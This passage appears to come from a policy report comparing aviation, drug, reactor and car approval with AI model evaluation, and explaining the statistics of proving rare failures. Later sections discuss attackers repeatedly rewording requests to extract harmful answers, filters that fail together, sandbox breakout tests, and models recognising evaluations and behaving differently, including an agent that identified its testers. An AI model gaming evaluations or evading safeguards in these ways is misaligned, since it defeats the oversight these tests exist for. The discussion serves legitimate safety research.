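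In March 2017, the month it certified the MAX, the FAA published a plan to reduce its direct involvement with manufacturers (*A Blueprint for AIR Transformation* (2017)). It would rely less on the many interactions that could delay projects, concentrate on the greatest risks, and give more freedom to companies with a good record of compliance. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts if the regulator can tell where the risks are, but with MCAS the FAA could not, because it was relying on Boeing to point them out.

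### The safety record

The MAX is an exception in an industry that has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The airlines' trade body, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. This safety record extends to new designs such as the 787, which had battery failures but carried passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal accident, in June 2025.

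The MAX had made somewhat more than half a million flights when the FAA grounded it. Two of those flights had crashed, a rate of three or four per million, or roughly 20 times the worldwide rate in 2024. Good pilots, air traffic control and maintenance had not made up for a serious design fault. The comparison suggests that most airliners are safe partly because their designs are sound, but it cannot show how much of the credit belongs to regulators and how much to manufacturers, who have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes.

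People disagreed about what the MAX's compliance with the rules showed. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that certain assumptions were at fault (AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*). The committee's Democratic staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the whole system was fundamentally flawed. The accident record supports the Republicans' narrower diagnosis. But a process that depends on assumptions needs some way to find the bad ones, and in this case they were found through two crashes.

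### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, much of which addresses specific failures in the MAX case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, and keep that information up to date. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve the individual employees who make findings on its behalf.

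The FAA did more of the work itself on the 737-7, and says it performed or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' behaviour. The 737-10 followed in October 2026, and Boeing (2026) calls it the first airliner certified to the full extent of the Act. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the 737-10's approval also gave airlines three years, until October 2029, to fit improvements to the angle-of-attack and alerting systems across the existing MAX fleet.

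Under the new process, the FAA can still approve an aircraft with known faults. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that Boeing and the FAA knew of a software glitch affecting the 737-10's navigation when the agency approved the aircraft. The FAA also still relies on the manufacturer. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have taken alternate weeks to issue airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA (2025)), although this task involves checking whether each aircraft matches an approved design. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including one to update the rule for changed designs.

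Nobody has measured how much time the Act adds to certification. The 737-8 took 13 months from first flight to certificate before the Act, and the 737-10 took 64 months after it, but the Act is only one of several differences between the two cases. Boeing blamed the pandemic for the 737-7's slow progress, and its engineers had to redesign the anti-ice system. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, and the FAA turned its attention to Boeing's factories. The FAA also had good reason to distrust Boeing, and might have examined its next aircraft more closely even without the Act. A clearer measurement will require an all-new airliner that goes through the whole process under the Act, from application to approval.

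## What determines the length of drug, reactor and car approval

Much of the time spent certifying an airliner goes on building and testing a physical machine. New drugs and nuclear reactors also take years to approve, though partly for other reasons. US carmakers, by contrast, need no safety approval before they sell a new model. Comparing these cases helps to separate delays caused by the product from delays caused by the regulator.

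### Drugs

A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, usually in three phases. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe Phase I as a check for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III as tests of safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then applies to the US drug regulator, the FDA, which takes up to two months to check the application before accepting it. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to decide within 10 months of acceptance, or six months if the drug could be a significant improvement. Amodei puts the typical time for the whole process at seven to eight years, so a 12-month review is at most about a seventh of it.

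Drug trials take years because researchers must wait for effects to appear in enough patients. They can shorten the wait by recruiting more people, but only up to a point. Suppose that 4% of patients with some condition have a heart attack each year, and that a new drug cuts this to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year trial needs about 10,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A two-year trial needs about 5,100, because each patient has twice as long to have a heart attack. A one-month trial would need about 130,000, and it would still miss any benefit or side effect that takes longer than a month to develop.

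Researchers can also measure an early sign of the outcome, called a surrogate endpoint. They might track the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs now win approval this way, and that experts still argue about whether this is wise. Much depends on whether companies complete the follow-up studies they promise. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 such studies five years later.

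### What an emergency could and could not speed up

Pfizer and BioNTech's covid-19 vaccine went from its first human trial to emergency authorisation in under eight months, between April and December 2020. The companies ran some animal studies alongside the first human trials, merged Phases II and III, and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Manufacturing early risked money but not patients' safety, because the companies would have thrown the doses away if the vaccine had failed. The FDA reviewed the application in three weeks.

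The main trial was much harder to shorten. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA then wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within weeks. Researchers also had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. They counted 170 cases of covid-19 among more than 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. A larger trial would have reached 170 cases sooner but would not have shortened the follow-up.

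Even this trial was too small to reveal a rare risk of heart inflammation, mostly in young men. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, after Americans had received more than 100 million doses of the vaccine. Full approval, which requires more evidence than an emergency authorisation, followed that August.

### Whether simulation could replace trials

Amodei thinks AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow steps in drug testing. His examples include modelling how a drug moves through the body, predicting toxicity without tests on several animal species, choosing doses, and using "synthetic control arms", in which a calculated comparison group replaces some real patients. He wants regulators to decide now what proof they would need before accepting such methods, so that unnecessary tests do not continue for years after the methods work.

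A synthetic control arm could at most halve the number of patients in a simple two-group trial, but the trial would still have to run long enough to show an effect. It would also lose some of the protection of random assignment. A reliable new surrogate endpoint could save years, especially for diseases of ageing, but researchers would first need long trials to show that it is reliable.

Amodei doesn't extend this argument to the assessment of AI models. He worries that regulators will be too slow with the products AI helps to create and too lenient with AI itself. Simulation is also less useful for assessing AI models. A drug simulation is a fast substitute for a slow product, but an AI model is already software that evaluators can run directly. They would need to simulate the people and organisations around it. For instance, simulated novices might replace the human participants in Anthropic's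 16-hour biology exercise.

Evaluators would first have to show that results from simulated novices predict what real novices achieve. Drug regulators can check a new method against decades of trial results, but AI evaluators have run few comparable human trials. A method that predicted well for one model might also fail for a more capable successor. Amodei's advice to set the standard of proof in advance would be as useful for AI as for drugs, but his confidence that the faster methods will soon meet that standard has less support for AI.

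### The review of NuScale's reactor

NuScale Power designed a small reactor that cools its core by natural circulation, without pumps. The company began talks with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2008 and applied for certification at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020. The final step, a federal rule certifying the design, came in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The process took six years from application, or about 15 from the first talks.

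NuScale says it spent over $500 million and more than two million labour hours preparing its application, and that the first phase of the review alone took 115,000 hours. *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, forecast that the NRC's fees, including those for the early talks, would total $67 million to $77 million, about a seventh of what NuScale spent on its application. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for six design certifications, ranging from 108,000 to 257,104. By comparison, the FAA spent 110,000 hours on the first 737 MAX.

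The NRC met its 42-month schedule for the technical review, but its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) describes a good deal of wasted effort. NuScale had applied before it finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. Tests during the review led to many changes to the valve system, which reviewers then had to examine. NuScale also asked for 60 days to answer each of the NRC's questions, and met that limit about 70% of the time. The NRC had divided the work among specialist teams, so reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor.

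Reviewers spent some of the time on serious hazards. Reactor operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. The reviewers considered whether the emergency cooling system could redistribute the boron so that the reaction restarted. This was one of 29 especially difficult issues that the NRC tracked. It led to a design change, and reviewers might have missed the problem in a shorter review.

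The review of NuScale's next design, a more powerful version based partly on the first, took about 22 months, from acceptance in July 2023 to approval in May 2025. NRC (2025) reported that the review finished early and under budget. The NRC's familiarity with the design probably explains much of the improvement over the first review, as the FAA's does when it certifies a derivative aircraft.

Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, wants the NRC to copy aviation by testing full-scale prototypes against fixed pass/fail criteria, instead of telling applicants how to design a reactor. Applicants would then have a clearer idea of what they had to prove. But a prototype reactor takes years to build, so his system might yield stronger evidence, but no sooner.

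### Deadlines for reactor reviews

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set an 18-month deadline for final decisions on new reactors, counted from the first required step. The NRC now allows 18 months for the final safety evaluation, but it counts only from when it accepts the application, and it has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule. It has also capped its fees. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new rules set strict completion dates for hearings in contested cases that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026.

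The NRC can shorten some reviews without requiring less evidence. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a report for a group that promotes nuclear power, found that legal, management and advisory reviews had at times taken about a third of the schedule. The NRC cut the planned review of a Wyoming reactor from 27 months to 19, largely by running those reviews in parallel. An October 2026 rule also lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes.

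Other ways of saving time could weaken the review. The NRC is losing staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that the people who left were the most experienced. A deadline would not have made NuScale finish its valve tests sooner. The NRC would have had to refuse the application until the tests were complete, decide without them, or miss the deadline. Refusing would have made the official review look shorter, but NuScale would have waited just as long for its certificate.

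### Cars

US law makes carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles. Emissions are different, because the Environmental Protection Agency must certify that a new model meets emissions rules before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, many of which specify a test and a passing result. In one test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the standard limits the forces on the dummies inside. The manufacturer decides what evidence it needs and attaches a label stating that the car complies, without waiting for NHTSA to approve it. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and tests them. When a manufacturer finds that its cars break a standard or have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, and it must repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall.

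European regulators require type approval, including for safety, before a new car model goes on sale, although much the same cars are sold without it in countries that rely on recalls. So the product doesn't fully determine whether approval comes first, and legislators have some choice. They can rely on recalls for cars because one faulty car seldom kills more than a few people, and accident reports can expose a defect while most of the affected cars can still be repaired.

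This can still lead to deaths. Heat and humidity slowly degraded the propellant in airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, until some exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. At least 28 people died in the United States, and carmakers recalled about 67 million inflators there. Approval before sale would probably not have helped, since the fault took years to develop and European regulators had approved cars with Takata airbags.

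Carmakers can now repair some faults remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the correction as a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. An AI developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers just as quickly, but it also needs to show that the correction works.

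### Which delays apply to AI models

| Product | Slowest step | Who produces the evidence | What they measure | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Waiting for effects in enough patients | The company, through clinical trials | Illness, survival or surrogate endpoints, and side effects | Further studies, side-effect reports, new warnings or withdrawal |
| NuScale's first reactor | Completing the design and tests, and answering reviewers | The designer, with some checking calculations by the NRC | Whether safety systems would control an accident | A separate licence to build and operate, then inspections |
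| US car | The manufacturer's own development and testing | The manufacturer | Compliance with safety standards | No safety approval; NHTSA tests samples and oversees recalls |
| Airliner | Building, testing and correcting the aircraft | The manufacturer, whose staff also make some official findings | Compliance with each rule in the certification basis | Fault reports, compulsory repairs or grounding |

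Companies produce most of the evidence in all four cases. In the three with a safety approval, they usually take much longer to produce it than the regulator takes to decide. AI assessment avoids two of the largest delays, because developers don't have to build a prototype of a trained model, and evaluators can test many copies of it instead of recruiting thousands of patients.

Assessing some AI harms also requires waiting for effects to appear. Evaluators can see within hours whether a model will write a working cyberattack, but a month is too short to find out whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot after a year of daily use. The Trump administration's scheme and Hassabis's proposal don't cover such slow harms. That makes their 30-day limits more reasonable, but passing either review is not evidence that a model is safe for prolonged use.

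NuScale's unfinished valve has the closest parallel in AI testing. A developer may still be adjusting a model or its safeguards while outsiders test an early version, so some of their results may be wrong for the version the public receives. A review could avoid this if its time limit began only when the developer handed over the version it meant to release, much as the FAA requires a test article to match the design. Slow answers would also be a problem, because if a developer took 60 days to answer a question, as NuScale could, a 30-day review would end before the reply arrived.

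### The argument over an FDA for AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Congress in 2023 that he would like an agency like the FDA to weigh the benefits and risks of AI before large-scale deployment. The main attraction of this model is that the FDA can both require testing and refuse approval. The regulator probably demands stronger evidence than companies would demand of themselves, so they test more thoroughly. Carpenter and Ezell explain these advantages but doubt that the model would work for frontier AI yet.

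Carpenter and Ezell first question what a regulator would be approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools until it becomes a different product with different risks. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them, while AI evaluators mostly test for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

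The FDA can also see drug development more easily than a regulator could see AI development. Companies must register a drug before they test it on people, but an AI developer could train or modify a model without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the largest training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect them. Licensing the few biggest developers is therefore more practical than licensing everybody who modifies a model.

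Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. In 1906, Congress let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale but gave it no power to approve them first. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of drug testing improved. AI regulators might likewise start with reporting rules and learn which tests work. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning. A temporary power to block models that fail a few tests for catastrophic abilities would reduce that danger without requiring the full range of measurements that the FDA has for drugs.

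Libertarian critics prefer lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval already exists alongside legal liability in medicine and elsewhere. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose combining the two differently, borrowing from a 1957 law that caps what US nuclear operators must pay after an accident. AI developers that earned a federal certificate for their safety practices would have their liability capped. This could attract companies without forcing them to seek approval, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that capping payments does not limit the harm itself. The cap would also reduce a developer's financial reason to prevent the largest accidents, so the certificate would need to be hard to earn.

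## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

A developer could try to earn a certificate by testing a model many times without a serious failure. But if serious failures are rare, a clean record is weaker evidence than most people expect. Its strength depends partly on simple arithmetic, which is the same for aircraft, cars and AI models.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. It works once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

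(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the product fails no more than about once in 100 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, or about 1.6 in 100 uses when n is 300.

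The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a developer who tested for five years instead of one month, at the same pace, would lower it by a factor of 60. But a tolerable rate of catastrophes can be thousands or millions of times lower than an ordinary failure rate.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly that long. The original 787 flew 4,645 test hours without crashing, which by itself rules out only a crash rate above about one in 1,500 hours.

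Such a strict target is justified. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours, so a failure rate of one in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser target for each of them would make a crash likely. Airline service can't confirm the target either. Even if no such failure occurred in all those hours, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 30 times the target.

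Driverless cars have a less demanding target, but testing them against it would still take years. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, starts from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. These figures assume that the cars do not change during the test and that every mile is a fair sample of normal driving. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could show that it was no worse than human drivers on injuries after 3.9 million miles without one, which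 would take about two months. That would be weak evidence about deaths unless the same faults cause both.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether testing more copies or using better statistics could solve the problem for aircraft software. They used a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for one failure in a system that just met it. The wait would be over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

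They also tried reliability growth models, which use the bugs engineers have already fixed to predict how often the corrected program will fail. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

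Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve the program less.

They also show that someone who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will last another t hours. Even odds on a billion more hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation. After a much shorter test, an observer could be that confident only if they were nearly that confident beforehand, and they would need evidence for that earlier confidence too.

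### What aviation relies on instead

DO-178C, the design assurance standard for airborne software, contains no numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier edition's explanation that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. They objected that regulators asked for a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not demonstrate it.

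Defenders of the standard later used this argument themselves, reasoning that if nobody could demonstrate the rate, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed. They wanted engineers to state how confident they were in each claim and to collect data on which practices work. Nobody was recording, for example, how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

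The standard still has a good record in practice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its makers failed to check the system properly against its safety requirements. They trace the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves, and cite the 737 MAX as an especially bad example.

This kind of service history is limited evidence about a method of building aircraft. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of success on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would still leave a one-in-12 chance of failure. The record is stronger evidence when a new design differs little from the old ones, which is one reason to change aircraft gradually.

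Redundancy helps most when the backups fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In one experiment, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing can't easily show whether failures are independent. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

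Other safeguards can also reduce how reliable each part has to be. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes an aircraft that uses machine learning to find the runway. In the paper's example, some of the aircraft's functions are allowed to fail only once in a billion approaches. The runway detector is allowed to fail once in 10,000, because conventional systems check its output and it does not steer the aircraft directly. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 approaches without a failure would be enough to show this, and engineers could realistically collect that many from recorded flights and validated simulations.

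Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach for AI, because they think random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give very little confidence. They would put a simple, thoroughly checked guard around the model. This works well when checking an output is easier than producing it. For instance, a guard could stop an AI controller from raising the pressure in a chemical plant above a fixed limit.

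Nobody has a comparable list of limits that every safe answer from a general-purpose chatbot would fall within. Developers use filters to catch dangerous answers, but many filters are machine-learning models too. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests and its filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. They may not, because a strangely worded request could easily cause both to fail.

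### A million clean conversations

By the same arithmetic, if a developer runs a million test conversations with an AI model and finds no serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 serious failures a day. Real tests are often much smaller. If Claude Mythos 5.2 had never broken out in its roughly 1,800 sandbox scenarios, the bound would have been only about one in 600.

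The table applies the rule to the limits that Durand and colleagues give for aviation's three most serious classes of failure.

| Class of failure in aviation | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Clean trials needed | Time on one aircraft, at an hour per trial | Failures a day at this rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 10,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 |
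| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1 |

Three billion conversations would be only three days of use for such a model. The developer could test thousands of copies in parallel, which would be expensive but would make a test of this length possible, as it is not for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli recognised a similar exception. If a system received one input a month and each input could be tested in a tenth of a second, engineers could test for failure rates in the one-in-a-billion range in 16 days. They did not think this helped with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

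Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests practical for ordinary software. The main remaining doubts, which also apply to AI, were whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could trust the program that judged the results.

Making the tests realistic is the harder problem. The 3/n rule assumes that test cases come from the same mix as cases in actual use. A developer can approximate that mix by replaying past conversations with a new model, but people may use a more capable model for new tasks. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

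A million conversations may contain far fewer than a million independent trials. Suppose that testers write 1,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. Their million conversations cover only 1,000 samples of the situations that could arise in use. If three situations in every 1,000 always caused a failure, the testers would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The bound on the failure rate is therefore 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to 3 million failures a day at a billion uses a day. More computing power would not lower this bound, because the testers would need more varied scenarios.

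People could not read a million conversations closely, so another model usually has to judge them. If that judge wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, people would have about 100 harmless ones to check, which is manageable. A judge that always missed some kind of harm would be much worse, because no number of clean results would be evidence about that harm.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

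Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate rare failures without running billions of tests. They extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour, even if it usually refuses. The highest p among 1,000 prompts tends to be larger than the highest among 100. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

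They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

An estimate within a factor of ten is useful for an event that nobody has yet observed. But most of the tests measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, because calculating the probability of any harmful answer at all takes much more computation. None of the forecasts covered more than 500,000 prompts, so a forecast for a billion would have to assume that the straight-line trend continues to 2,000 times as many prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in use come from the same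 source as those in the test, which leaves out attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails.

The probabilities for individual prompts matter because a model can give different answers to the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

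Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so the researchers also developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make it misbehave more readily, collect its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times likelier than the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This gave estimates similar to those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

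An estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request without trying to trick Phi-4, and Phi-4 had a 19% chance of answering one of the new versions. They could predict the worst results in a large set of rewordings from a smaller sample of it, but this again assumes that future requests will be similar. Their shortcut also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

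*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how rare a failure is using only a model's answers. The researchers send the model random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, try variations on them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each of four rounds, the remaining prompts represent about one in 10,000 of the original mix. Ordinary red-teaming can find the same failures but can't show how common they are.

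Using this method, Eshra and colleagues found extreme behaviour in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. But the behaviour was excessively long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power and is seldom dangerous. The prompts were also artificial strings of words chosen by a mathematical procedure. The researchers therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often people will encounter the behaviour.

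### The proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to certify AI systems against a numerical limit on how often they fail, as in aviation. A public authority first sets the limit and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then uses a statistical test to show that the system meets the limit. Perl had earlier co-written *Beyond Benchmarks*, which cast doubt on whether benchmarks could support regulation at all.

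The test starts with an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. Testers make many slightly altered copies, perhaps with glare or a scratched lens, and record how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

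In earlier research, the test's results differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance. For language models, the scores often do not follow a normal distribution when the alterations are typing errors, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison, the estimates were still off by at most 0.17 percentage points. But an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion, so the comparison does not show whether the test works for failures that rare.

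Levy and Perl apply the one-in-a-billion limit to an automatic braking system as a worked example, but do not certify a real one. They say developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use for the margin of error, a margin of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 million photographs. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million photographs a second.

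The proposal is much more practical for limits of around one in 1,000, especially if other safeguards protect against the remaining failures. Its best feature, which doesn't depend on the statistics, is that the authority would have to say publicly, before testing, how many failures it would accept. No current scheme for reviewing frontier models requires this. But the certificate would not cover inputs outside the agreed range, and Levy and Perl deliberately exclude malicious attacks.

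### People who search for failures

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target also leaves out sabotage. It covers failures caused by chance or design mistakes, while governments deal with attackers through separate measures such as airport security. Separating the two is harder for AI, because some of the worst harms people fear involve attackers who deliberately look for a model's weaknesses.

For attackers, the arithmetic of the 3/n rule works in reverse. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times, someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it, and someone who asks 30,000 times has a 95% chance. A program can send the requests automatically. An attacker who also varies the wording may need far fewer attempts, as the Phi-4 example suggests.

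The average failure rate among ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of security against misuse. A more useful measure is how much skill, time and money a determined attacker would need. Red teams can estimate this by recording how long they take to break a model's safeguards, although a failed attempt shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods it tried. Developers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts. But attackers who obtain the model's weights can try as often as their computers allow, without the developer seeing.

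## Whether AI models behave the same when tested and when used

Calculations about rare failures assume that a product behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is a safe assumption for an airframe, because a wing bends equally far under a given load in a test rig and in the air. But a language model's instructions and surroundings often contain clues that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If the model then behaves differently, this undermines the safety assessment.

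Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency certified the cars for several years, although on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and a longer laboratory test would not have revealed it.

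Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but a model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. Anthropic thinks its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

### Recognising a test and reacting to it

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on records of agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools, than on ordinary chats.

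Models also mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced this suspicion in about 13% of an automated auditor's conversations. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced it much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer points out that Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an open-source agent placed in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

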